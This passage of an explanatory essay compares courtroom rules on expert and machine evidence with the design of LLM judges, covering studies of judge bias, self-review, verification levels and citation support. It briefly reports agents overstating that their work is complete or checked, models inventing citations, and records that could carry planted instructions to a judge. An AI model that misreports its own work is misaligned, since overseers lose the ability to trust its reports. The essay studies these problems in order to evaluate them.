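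Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, objected that a scientist can reasonably draw a conclusion from many studies together even if none of them would justify it alone. He is right up to a point. If four independent studies each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio is about 5, which would raise a probability of 50% to 84%. But a study that does not mention PCBs provides almost no evidence about them, so its ratio should be close to 1. If the rice oil could fully explain the Japanese result, that study's ratio is also 1, and the other two studies raise the probability to only 69%. An expert who relies on the combined weight of the evidence therefore needs to explain how much each study contributes and why.

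The ruling is also narrower than the famous phrase suggests. The Court held that appeal courts should overturn a trial judge's decision on expert testimony only if the judge has abused their discretion. It said a judge may find the gap between data and opinion too wide, which leaves room for another judge to admit similar testimony. Excluding the opinions meant only that Joiner's side had not shown enough to put them before a jury, not that PCBs had played no part in his illness.

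### What the 2023 amendment clarified

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the Supreme Court adopted the more-likely-than-not standard in 1987 for the facts on which admissibility depends, but the text of Rule 702 did not include it. Many courts treated the rule's requirements as matters of weight and left them to the jury. The 2023 amendment added the standard to the text and made clear that the side offering the opinion must meet it.

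Under Rule 702, a judge must find that an expert's method is more likely reliable than not before the jury can hear the testimony. A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that the method is reliable should therefore exclude the testimony, even if a reasonable jury could find the method reliable. The jury would hear it under the weaker standard that Rule 602 applies to a witness's personal knowledge. The judge does not have to agree with the expert's conclusion to admit the testimony under Rule 702.

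The amendment also changed part (d), which used to require that the expert had reliably applied the method and now requires that the opinion itself reflect a reliable application. According to the committee's note, the change is partly meant to prevent overstatement. A forensic examiner who compares marks by eye should not claim absolute certainty, because that method can produce errors. An expert with good data and a sound method can therefore still break the rule by sounding too sure.

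### Whether judges and jurors notice bad science

Rule 702 depends on trial judges being able to recognise an unreliable method. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, describes it as a paradox that courts call experts because judges and jurors lack the experts' knowledge, and then ask those same judges and jurors to evaluate what the experts say. She cites a finding that only 7.35% of federal judges had majored in science or technology at college.

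Jurors do notice some flaws in an expert's study. *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, 2009) reports an experiment in which 248 people eligible for jury service read about a trial where an expert described his own study. The study was sound in one version. In the others, it lacked a control group, had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or gave the experimenter a chance to influence the outcome. Participants rated the study lower than the sound version only when the control group was missing. That may be the easiest flaw to see, since a reader only has to notice that there is nothing to compare the result with.

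Trial judges did no better in a survey by Kovera and McAuliff (2000), *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*. They sent 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case and of the research an expert wanted to present. Only 17% would have admitted the evidence, and neither flaws in the research nor peer review significantly affected that decision.

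The result is worrying but less conclusive than it sounds. Seventeen per cent of 144 is about 24 judges, divided among the different versions of the research, so the survey could have missed a sizeable effect. The judges also had no help, whereas in a real case the opposing side has every reason to point out a missing control group and can hire its own expert to explain why the omission matters. The survey is better evidence of what judges notice unaided than of how often bad science gets through a contested hearing.

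Hans finds more encouraging results in research on real trials. In a classic study of criminal cases, judges privately recorded the verdict they would have given, and it matched the jury's in 78% of trials, the same figure as for civil trials. Most disagreements came in cases where the evidence could support either verdict. But agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, as Hans acknowledges, and some of it would happen by chance. Two people who each convicted three defendants in four at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Other studies she reviews support juries more strongly, because they find that the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than any other factor. These results cover trials in general, though, and a jury could do well in most trials and still miss a confound.

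Passing the judge's review may itself make testimony more persuasive. In *The Gatekeeper Effect*, Schweitzer and Saks (2009) found that scientific evidence persuaded people more as trial testimony than outside court, because people assume a judge has already checked the evidence presented at trial.

That assumption is reasonable only if judges admit sound research more often than flawed research. Suppose half of the studies that experts want to present are sound, and jurors believe judges admit 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the rest. Admission would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, and jurors would be 80% confident in a study they know nothing else about. If judges actually admit 17% of both kinds, admission is no evidence that a study is sound, and jurors should still be only 50% confident in it. Judges would exclude most of the flawed studies and the same share of the sound ones, and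 jurors would trust the admitted studies too much.

### Machine output without an expert

If an expert uses an AI system to reach an opinion, Rule 702 covers the result. The law is less clear when no expert testifies. A police officer might type a photograph into a facial recognition program and tell the jury whose name came up, without knowing how the program works. Furman's committee, which advises the federal judiciary on the evidence rules, proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases.

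UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the text of the rule that the committee recommended, by a vote of eight to one, for public comment in 2025. The rule applies when "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness" and the evidence would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The court must then find that the evidence meets Rule 702(a) to (d). The proposed rule exempts "the output of basic scientific instruments".

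Supporters of the proposal say that a party should not be able to avoid Rule 702 by offering AI output without an expert witness. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders already see such evidence in their cases. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships. The second tool's output is an opinion, much like a human analyst's.

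Opponents questioned both the need for a rule and the wording of this one. The Justice Department's representative said that the problem had yet to appear in court and that trial judges could already require an expert. In written testimony for a January hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026), one critic reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. This is weak evidence against urgency, because courts are unlikely to write an opinion if nobody objects to the output or the case ends in a plea.

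The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, argued that the text would encourage the unreliable evidence it was supposed to stop. Other comments explain that this might happen because lawyers can infer from a rule setting conditions for using AI output without an expert that they may do so, and because a program is harder to question than a person.

The committee rewrote the draft in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" rather than everything machine-generated, which some people had feared might include emails and faxes. It also requires notice to the other side and drops the exemption for instruments. Most importantly, the side offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

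This answers much, but not all, of the complaint about encouragement. The expert has to satisfy the judge, but the draft does not require anyone to appear before the jury, so jurors could still receive the output with nobody to question about it. The committee considered requiring an expert at trial too, and recognised that this would make the new rule much the same as Rule 702.

### Questioning a source that cannot take the stand

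Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has worked with the committee on Rule 707, set out much of the theory in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She argues that when a party offers a machine's output as true, the fact-finder relies on the machine much as it relies on a witness. Just as a person's statement can mislead because the speaker lied, misremembered, misperceived or spoke unclearly, a machine's output can mislead because of a faulty design, a wrong input or an assumption that does not fit the case. Jurors cannot detect these faults from the output, and an oath or a lawyer's questions would do little to expose them.

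Roth therefore looks for tests that suit machines. The opposing side might examine how a program works, run it on different inputs, or compare its output with earlier results. Independent researchers can measure how often it is wrong. Some of these tests are better than any available for human witnesses, because a witness can't see the same accident again under slightly different conditions.

Anyone can question a language model and get an answer, which resembles cross-examination, but the model's explanation may not describe what produced the output. When Marioriyad and colleagues tested GPT-4o, swapping the date labels revealed an influence that its explanations never mentioned.

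The draft note to Rule 707 follows a similar approach. Furman lists questions for the court to consider, including these:

- Do the training data represent the people or circumstances in this case?
- Has anyone validated the system in conditions close enough to these?
- What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce the output?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer had access to it?

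The draft note says that when nobody can explain how a system reached a result, a court should usually find the system's method unproved, but an expert can overcome the problem by showing how the system was trained and that it seldom makes mistakes. At an earlier meeting, covered in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, committee member Judge Richard Sullivan said that a machine no witness can explain may still be reliable, although the usual *Daubert* analysis won't work on it.

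There are two ways to support a conclusion without relying on the source's word, and Joiner's experts had used neither. One is to show the steps that lead to the conclusion, and the other is to show how often the source has been right about similar questions.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes that courts apply the hearsay rule to statements by AI as they do to statements by people, and use the existing framework to decide which to admit. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), gives the example of a victim or police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the witness this, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out.

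The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the lack of cross-examination is the usual reason for excluding hearsay, so it also supports Bellin's proposal. The harder problem is how to show that the evidence is reliable. A party can often bring a human speaker to court, but with AI it has to offer some other proof of reliability, and the questions in the draft note would still need answers.

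### A rule that has stalled

The comment period closed on 16 February 2026. Of the 59 comments the committee had received by then, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May the committee chose not to advance the rule or publish the revised draft, and decided to discuss the rule with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

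The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were close to shelving the judiciary's wider project on AI evidence. The objections included the burden on lawyers, the speed of the technology and the difficulty of defining AI.

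### A question for AI evaluators

An AI evaluator can borrow the central question from *Joiner* and ask which part of a conclusion follows from the material shown and which part rests only on the author's assurance.

Suppose a shopkeeper gives a model a spreadsheet of orders and asks whether to reverse a recent price rise. The model replies that, after removing duplicate orders, it found that weekly sales had fallen by 12%. It adds that the price rise drove customers to competitors and that reversing it will bring them back. The LLM judge assessing this reply also has the spreadsheet.

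| Part of the answer | What the spreadsheet shows | What rests on the model's word |
|---|---|---|
| Sales fell by 12% once duplicates were removed | Every order, so the judge can repeat the calculation | Nothing, if the judge does so |
| The price rise caused the fall | The fall came after the price rise | That nothing else changed, such as the season or the stock |
| Customers went to competitors | Nothing | All of it |
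| Reversing the rise will bring them back | Nothing | All of it |

The first row satisfies parts (b) to (d) of Rule 702. The second, like Joiner's case, starts from real data but draws a conclusion that goes beyond what they support. Adding "in my experience" would not connect the data to the conclusion. The draft note to Rule 707 repeats an existing principle that an expert who relies on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion. The model could do this by citing what happened after earlier price changes.

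The judge should combine its doubts about each step of the argument. If it is 98% sure that sales fell, gives a 60% chance that the price rise was the cause and, if so, a 50% chance that reversing it would work, it should be about 29% confident in the whole argument (0.98 × 0.6 × 0.5). A judge that passes the answer because its arithmetic is correct is trusting the recommendation as much as the calculation.

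Similarly, the coding agent that broke cleo's decorators concluded that its work was complete, but its 41 passing tests did not establish that.

A developer has to decide how heavily to penalize an unsupported step. Rule 702 puts the burden on the side that offers the opinion, and an evaluator can likewise withhold credit for a step that the author could have supported but did not. The evaluator should not mark the step as false, because it may well be true that the price rise drove customers away. Some requests, such as those for a forecast or a judgment of taste, can't be fully supported, and there it is fair to expect the author not to sound surer than the material allows.

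Rewarding support also encourages models to produce material that only looks like support. Naboulsi's models invented far more citations when the prompt asked for sources. The evaluator therefore has to test whether the material bears on the conclusion, and the survey of Florida judges suggests that this is the hard part. Telling a model to check may achieve little, since Zhou's judge accepted most of the wrong answers even when prompted to recompute them.

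Kovera and McAuliff's design would work well for testing AI judges. A developer could write one conclusion, support it with a sound study in some versions and a flawed one in others, and keep the length and tone the same. A judge that gives every version the same score is relying on the presence of a study and ignoring its quality. Adding a short critique from an opponent to half of the versions would show whether the judge cannot recognise the flaw or does not check for it.

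## Instructions to disregard, for juries and for LLM judges

Under Rule 702, a trial judge examines an expert's opinion before the jury hears it. Other rulings come only after a witness has said something the jury should not have heard, so the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. Courts also give limiting instructions, which allow jurors to use a piece of evidence for only one purpose. For example, jurors may consider a defendant's old conviction when deciding whether to believe his testimony, but not as a sign that he committed this crime. An LLM judge that has read a whole response is in much the same position as these jurors, and a developer can try the same remedy by adding an instruction to the prompt.

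Courts presume that jurors obey, although many lawyers doubt it. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court called the idea that instructions could undo the damage "unmitigated fiction". Appeals courts still repeatedly accept them as enough to protect a defendant's rights, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*

### How well jurors disregard evidence

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence still swayed verdicts in its direction after a judge told jurors to ignore it. They describe this effect as small but "quite robust". When a lawyer contested evidence and the judge admitted it, the dispute made the evidence stand out, and it had a significant effect on verdicts.

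Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, concludes from the same research that instructions work, though imperfectly. Results in the 33 published experiments he lists range from complete success to backfiring. Some compared jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither. A difference between those groups shows that the instruction did not work perfectly, but measuring how much it helped requires a third group that heard the evidence without the instruction.

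*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) included all three groups. Its American participants played jurors in the trial of a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe, and the evidence was deliberately balanced. Some participants also learned of an illegal wiretap in which the man admitted the theft. The percentages below follow from the paper's odds ratios.

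| What the jurors heard | Share voting guilty |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| The same, with the explanation that it violated his constitutional rights | 83% |
| The same, with a warning that ignoring it is hard and a request to make an effort | 75% |
| The same, with 50 cents for matching the majority of jurors who never heard it | 75% |

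The plain instruction removed about 12 of the 38 points the wiretap had added, and no version removed all of them. Only about 88 people received each version, so the differences between the four could be due to chance. The cash offer was also a poor test, because most jurors who never heard the wiretap voted guilty, so a juror who predicted them correctly would have voted guilty too. The first two groups and the instructed groups came from separate recruitment rounds, which makes the size of the improvement less certain, but the gap between 56% and 94% is too large for that to explain.

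Engel and colleagues had expected the defendant's criminal record to sway jurors as well, but none of five versions had a significant effect. Among jurors asked to make an effort to ignore the record, 40% gave guilty verdicts, compared with 56% of jurors who had never heard of it. The difference may be due to chance, since it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But it shows how an instruction could overcorrect when the evidence had little influence to begin with.

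### Stories, resistance and reasons

One explanation for these failures is that jurors do not store evidence as separate items. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington proposed that jurors build a story from what they hear and interpret later evidence through that story. A juror who has heard a confession may take the defendant's nervousness as a sign of guilt, and may still do so after setting the confession aside. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) illustrates the problem with a vague paragraph about sorting things into piles and not doing too many at once. Once readers learn that its title is "washing clothes", they can no longer read it as they did before.

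Sklansky replies that jurors revise their stories of the case throughout a trial as new evidence comes in, so they may also be able to remove evidence from them. He distinguishes forgetting evidence from not using it. People who try not to think of a white bear think of it more than once a minute, but jurors only have to leave the evidence out of their reasoning.

Jurors may also resent an order to ignore relevant evidence, since it restricts how they do their job. Psychologists call the urge to do something because it is forbidden "reactance". In one experiment on Sklansky's list, jurors ignored a police officer's inadmissible testimony only if the judge did not tell them to ignore it. The stated objection in that trial was close to meaningless, which may have made the order more irritating.

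Steblay and colleagues found that jurors complied better with an instruction to disregard evidence when the judge explained that it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant than when the judge gave no reason or said it had been illegally obtained. This makes sense if jurors mainly want an accurate verdict. Discounting an unreliable source helps them reach one, but a confession recorded without a warrant is just as informative as one recorded with a warrant. In Engel and colleagues' experiment, the constitutional explanation worked no better than the plain instruction.

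A developer who tells an LLM judge to ignore unverifiable claims has the better kind of reason, because the purpose is accuracy. But juries seem to follow instructions better when they deliberate, perhaps because jurors remind each other of the rule, and an LLM judge usually decides alone.

### What sitting judges could ignore

Trial judges know the rules of evidence and apply them every day. Wistrich and colleagues gave judges seven invented cases to see whether this helps. The judges had difficulty ignoring five kinds of information:

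- a demand made during settlement talks
- a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege
- the sexual history of an alleged rape victim
- a plaintiff's criminal convictions
- information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing

This information affected decisions even when the judges had been reminded that it was inadmissible or had excluded it themselves. They did ignore information that the authorities had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had probable cause to make it.

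Wistrich and colleagues point out that both successes directly involved constitutional rights. Practice may also explain them, since judges regularly have to assess a search by what the police knew beforehand. Two cases are too few to decide between these explanations. Either way, training did not give the judges a general ability to disregard what they knew.

Wistrich and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the information from whoever decides the case. A judge who supervises settlement talks should not then decide the facts of the same case. They also favour jury trials, because a judge can shield jurors from inadmissible evidence but has to hear it to decide whether to admit it.

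### Warning an LLM judge about a bias

Yin and colleagues tested the same remedy on LLM judges. The ordinary prompt in their experiments already told the judge to "avoid any potential bias" and be as objective as possible, so the judges made their errors on invented research despite that instruction.

They then made the instruction specific. Their term "bias awareness" means only that the prompt names and describes the bias, not that anyone measured the judge's self-knowledge. They warned the judge about authority, telling it that fake citations and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct and that a casual or unsure answer may still be right. Confident wording and formatting each have their own warning. In the formatting test, the wrong solution to a mathematics problem had step headings, typeset equations and a boxed result, while the right one was plain text.

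The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer. The last column gives the results of a second remedy, in which the judge reviews its own verdict.

| What made the wrong answer attractive | Judge | Ordinary prompt | Specific warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented research | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
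| Certain wording | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Textbook formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning helped most with invented research, where the judges had done worst. Across all seven biases in the study, it lowered 7 of the 21 scores, but none by more than 1.8 points. With Claude as the judge, Yin and colleagues report that the warning corrected 62 of the 106 errors on invented research. The accuracy figures imply a net gain of only 59 correct verdicts, so the warning must also have turned three right verdicts into wrong ones.

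These tests can't show whether the warning makes judges too suspicious of citations. In every pair, the answer with the invented research was wrong and the casual one was right. A judge that took the warning as "choose the answer without citations" would have scored 100%, but it would fail on ordinary questions where the better answer cites a genuine source. This is a real risk because citations already made some of the models in Khurana and colleagues' study less willing to accept true claims. A fair test would include pairs in which the answer with the citation is right.

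### Having the judge review its own verdict

Self-review takes three steps:

1. The judge chooses an answer under the ordinary prompt, without giving an explanation.
2. The same model receives the question, both answers, the choice and a description of one bias. It reasons step by step about whether that bias affected the choice, and concludes "yes" or "no".
3. The judge receives this analysis and its earlier choice, and decides again.

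Accuracy or consistency rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The largest gain was from 76.4% to 91.6%, for Gemma on arithmetic problems where the wrong solution was longer. A warning about length had not helped Gemma on these problems.

The second step lets the model write out its reasoning, so a second look might have helped even without any mention of bias. Yin and colleagues partly tested this by asking Claude to look for "any systematic bias". On the long solutions, accuracy was 94.0% at first, 94.8% after this general review and 98.6% after a review that named the bias. Naming the bias also helped more than the general review with invented research, but it made little difference for several other biases.

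On invented research, self-review corrected 28 of Claude's errors and the warning corrected 62, but self-review didn't turn any correct verdicts into wrong ones. Its second step may partly explain the smaller number of corrections. That step prompts the model to consider what caused the verdict, although the developer needs to know whether the verdict is wrong, and instructs it to answer "no" in ambiguous cases. This could explain why Claude recognised a fraudulent paper and still reported no bias.

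The problem does not seem to be that Claude is reluctant to contradict itself. When Yin and colleagues told it that a different model had made the choice, its accuracy changed by no more than 0.8 points. They also tried an outside reviewer, a smaller model trained to detect four other biases. It helped with invented research but lowered five of the nine scores in the table.

### Checking whether a judge ignored a label

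When an LLM judge says it disregarded a citation, that is an unverified claim about its own behaviour, like an agent's claim that it ran the tests. The judge's explanation is poor evidence of whether a label affected its verdict, since LLM judges in earlier experiments seldom mentioned labels that had changed their verdicts. A better check is to give the judge the same texts with and without the label and compare the verdicts.

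Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, built their test on this idea. In most of their experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so close in quality that two people called 94 and 92 out of 100 pairs a tie. The judges saw each pair under several conditions:

- no labels
- labels naming one summary as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of an older automatic method
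- the same labels swapped
- placebo labels that carried no information
- swapped labels, followed after the verdict by the original ones

They also compared three ways of judging. In the first, the judge gave a verdict directly. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict. In the third, it wrote notes on those four points with quotations, could not change the notes afterwards, and had to base its scores on them alone. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's verdicts for summary A, for summary B and for a tie over 1,000 comparisons.

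| Labels | Direct verdict | Four criteria | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 / 460 / 0 | 97 / 63 / 840 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| A is by an LLM, B by the older method | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Swapped | 800 / 200 / 0 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Placebo | 960 / 40 / 0 | 540 / 220 / 240 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

Labels clearly changed Gemma's verdicts unless it used locked notes. A simple preference for LLM writing does not explain the pattern, because swapping the labels should then have moved most verdicts to summary B. Instead, verdicts shifted towards summary A whichever way the labels were assigned. The cause might be A's position in the prompt, although Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order.

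The last condition is just as hard to interpret. Mistral-7B chose summary A every time, whether the labels were original or swapped. Yet when told after a verdict that the labels had been wrong, it changed its verdict in 76% of cases. A preference for one label can't explain both results. The model may tend to change its answer when someone follows up with new information, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did with customers' replies in Yao and colleagues' tests.

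Locked notes kept such changes to between 5% and 22%, compared with 76% to 85% for direct verdicts. They also reduced the effect of a cue inside the text. When Tapwal and colleagues rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone, direct verdicts shifted towards it by 4 to 11 points, and verdicts with locked notes shifted by no more than 2. Thinking about the four criteria without locking the notes increased the shift to 8 to 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone gets extra credit under criteria such as fluency.

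The five judges were small open models, all much less capable than current ones, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The judges with locked notes also called most pairs a tie. Ties were correct for these summaries, but the experiment does not show how well the method picks the better of two summaries that differ slightly.

The measurements of the explanations are less convincing. Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale with a maximum of 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. By their formula, anything above 0.5 means two explanations point in opposite directions, which is implausible for two comments on the same summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

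### Ignore it, remove it or score first

A developer who does not want a claim to sway the judge can tell the judge to ignore it, delete it beforehand, or have the judge score the rest of the response before seeing the claim.

Researchers have measured instructions most directly. A specific warning clearly helps against invented research, but even with it, Gemma chose the wrong answer in a quarter of the pairs. Instructions can also make a judge too strict. A firm one led Claude Haiku 5.5 to approve fewer of the requests that deserved approval.

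The wiretap experiment directly compares trying to disregard evidence with removing it. Jurors who never heard the tape voted guilty 56% of the time, compared with 75% to 83% for those who heard it and tried to disregard it. The evidence on removal is patchier for LLM judges. Hiding the labels brought Gemma-2-9B's direct verdicts close to an even split, but deleting agents' closing messages improved Advani's judges only slightly. Yin and colleagues did not test pairs with the citations taken out, so their results can't show whether removal would have worked better than the warning.

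Scoring first is still only a proposal for claims inside a response. The judge would score a version without the claims, then score the full response. The developer would keep both scores, and the difference would show how much the claims changed the judge's score. Locked notes don't test this, because the judge could see the labels while writing them. The closest evidence comes from Zhou's arithmetic judge, which accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. The developer would need to record the first score outside the judge's control, since Tapwal and colleagues' judges readily changed their verdicts when given new labels.

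The best remedy also depends on how informative the claim is. In the wiretap experiment, the plain instruction cut the tape's effect on the odds of a guilty verdict from a factor of 12.5 to 3.6, which is about the square root. Suppose a warning also reduced the effect to its square root for a judge that gives "I checked this" a likelihood ratio of 3 when the true ratio is 1.125. If 60% of answers are right, the warning would lower the judge's confidence in an answer with the phrase from 82% to 72%. The correct figure is 63%, so deleting the phrase, which gives 60%, would be more accurate than the warning.

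If the true ratio is 7, as it was for "DONE" when agents had to see their measurements first, the judge's confidence should be 91%. It would come closest with no remedy, at 82%, compared with 72% after the warning and 60% after deletion.

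## Filters for claims a response makes about itself

Checking a claim that a response makes about itself lets the judge keep true claims and drop false ones. This takes more work than deleting the claim or telling the judge to ignore it, but those methods don't show whether the claim is true. Developers have built several kinds of filter, each of which checks a different part of a claim.

Suppose a customer asks a shop whether her warranty is on file, and the shop's agent replies, "I searched the database and found no matches." The customer will conclude that the shop has no record of her warranty, but that doesn't follow from the reply. If the agent misspelled her surname, it did search and find no matches, yet the warranty may still be on file.

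### Who sets the test

*Grading the Graders* (Yajie Yin, 2026) sorts verification methods into levels by what their verdicts are based on and what a pass guarantees. The last column below applies these levels to the customer's warranty.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's word | Nothing | The agent says it double-checked |
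| L1 | A fixed rule drawn from the task | The response meets the rule | A program finds a search command in the log |
| L2 | Independent evidence | The stated answer is right | The database's own record shows that the search returned zero rows |
| L3 | An exact definition of one property, which a program can decide | Nothing is missing, for that property | A program compares her warranty number with every row |
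| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of problems | Nothing is missing, for that class | A proof that the search software never skips a matching row |
| L5 | A method that works for any claim | Impossible to achieve | None |

Most checks confirm that the proposed answers are right but can't show that none are missing. In one of Yin's tests, a model gave 2 as the answer to a problem whose answers were 0 and 2. The checker substituted 2, found that it worked, and passed the answer without trying 0, which the model hadn't proposed.

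"No matches" is a claim that nothing was missed, so a single empty search can't establish it. A program can establish it for an exact question, such as whether any row contains a certain warranty number, but not for a claim like "nobody has reported a similar fault", because "similar" has no exact definition.

Yin rates a second language model's judgment as L0, although it may look like an L2 check because the model is separate from the agent. The model is external but not independent. Independent evidence goes wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent's errors, but two language models tend to make the same mistakes.

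Suppose the agent searches for the wrong name in 20% of cases. A checker that also errs 20% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would miss a fifth of those mistakes, so 4% of all replies would be wrong and still pass. A checker with similar training might repeat three-quarters of the agent's mistakes, which would raise the figure to 15%. Independence is a matter of degree, though Yin treats it as all or nothing. Two models from different developers probably share fewer errors than two copies of one model.

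An L0 check can still work. Yin tried three checks from NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source safety software, in which a language model makes each decision. Over 30 runs of each test, the input check blocked every attack and the fact check flagged every contradiction, but the output check blocked nothing. A higher level does not make a system more accurate. On 20 mathematics problems, a model with Yin's full verification system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the same model alone got all 20 right each time.

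The boundaries between levels are also debatable. Language models that applied Yin's procedure agreed fairly well with each other but only moderately with Yin, and no other person has tried it. The levels are still a reasonable way to order the filters, from those where a model sets its own test to those that check against an outside answer key.

### The agent checks its own work

The simplest filter is to ask the agent whether it is sure. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such a check is. Ten agents worked on command-line tasks. The researchers found the point in each log where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state and ran the official tests on it. They then compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

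Agents checked their work more than 99% of the time. They caught 61.4% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of the right ones. A solution was right only 51.5% of the time when the agent's check found no error, and wrong 92.7% of the time when it found one.

These rates give "I checked and found no errors" a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and "I found an error" a ratio of about 6 in the other direction, as expected for a statement against interest. Checking still helped the agents, whose success rate rose by 25 points on average between the first complete solution and the final one.

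"I found no errors" has the same weakness as "I found no matches", because both depend on where the agent looked. An agent that misspelled the customer's surname may well repeat the mistake when it checks.

### A judge that repeats the search

A judge that can gather its own evidence doesn't have to take the agent's word. The survey by You and colleagues describes four mechanisms that such judges combine. In the warranty case, they might work like this:

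- Planning: the judge decides to check both the agent's log and the database.
- Tools: it runs its own query.
- Memory: it stores the result, so that later checks can use it.
- Collaboration: a second judge looks for reasons to doubt the result.

Judges also differ in how they decide to use a tool. Some follow a fixed rule, such as querying the database whenever a response mentions it. Others search only when the evidence they already have seems weak. A more flexible judge chooses each check based on the last result, so it might search for a customer by email address after a search by surname finds nothing. A judge can also create new evidence, for example by adding a test record to see whether the agent's query finds it.

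The survey discusses the drawbacks of these checks without measuring them. Every check takes time and computing power, and delays add up when one check has to wait for another. The judge may also check the wrong claim or misread a result, and its verdict will then look better supported than it is. Access to tools creates security risks too. A warranty record could contain a planted instruction to the judge, and a judge with permission to edit the database could damage it.

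A judge that repeats the search also needs a copy of the database as it was when the agent searched. Otherwise, if an employee enters the warranty an hour after the agent's search, the judge will find it and wrongly conclude that the agent lied.

You et al. compared five evidence-gathering or multi-step judges with three ordinary reward models that reason before they score. On RM-Bench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 83.7%. The best ordinary model scored 73.9%, and the other four judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. On JudgeBench, a similar test with harder questions, the best ordinary model scored 67.7% and TIR-Judge scored 66.7%.

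This is only a weak argument against gathering evidence. The systems use different underlying models, and both benchmarks supply finished texts, so they seldom test whether a judge can find a missing record. A fairer test would include cases where a judge can't reach a verdict from the text alone.

Even then, the judge would be only partly independent of the agent. The database supplies the result, but a language model chooses the query and may choose the same bad one the agent did.

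### Following citations to their sources

When a response cites a web page, a filter can open and read the page. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, did this for reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. A program extracted each citation and the sentences it was cited for. The researchers then tested whether the link worked, and used a language model to judge whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentences.

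For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the pages supported the facts only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. A filter that only checks for a working link to a relevant page would therefore pass many unsupported claims.

More searching made this worse. The researchers gave two models different limits on the number of tool calls, and the table shows the share of citations that supported the facts.

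| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

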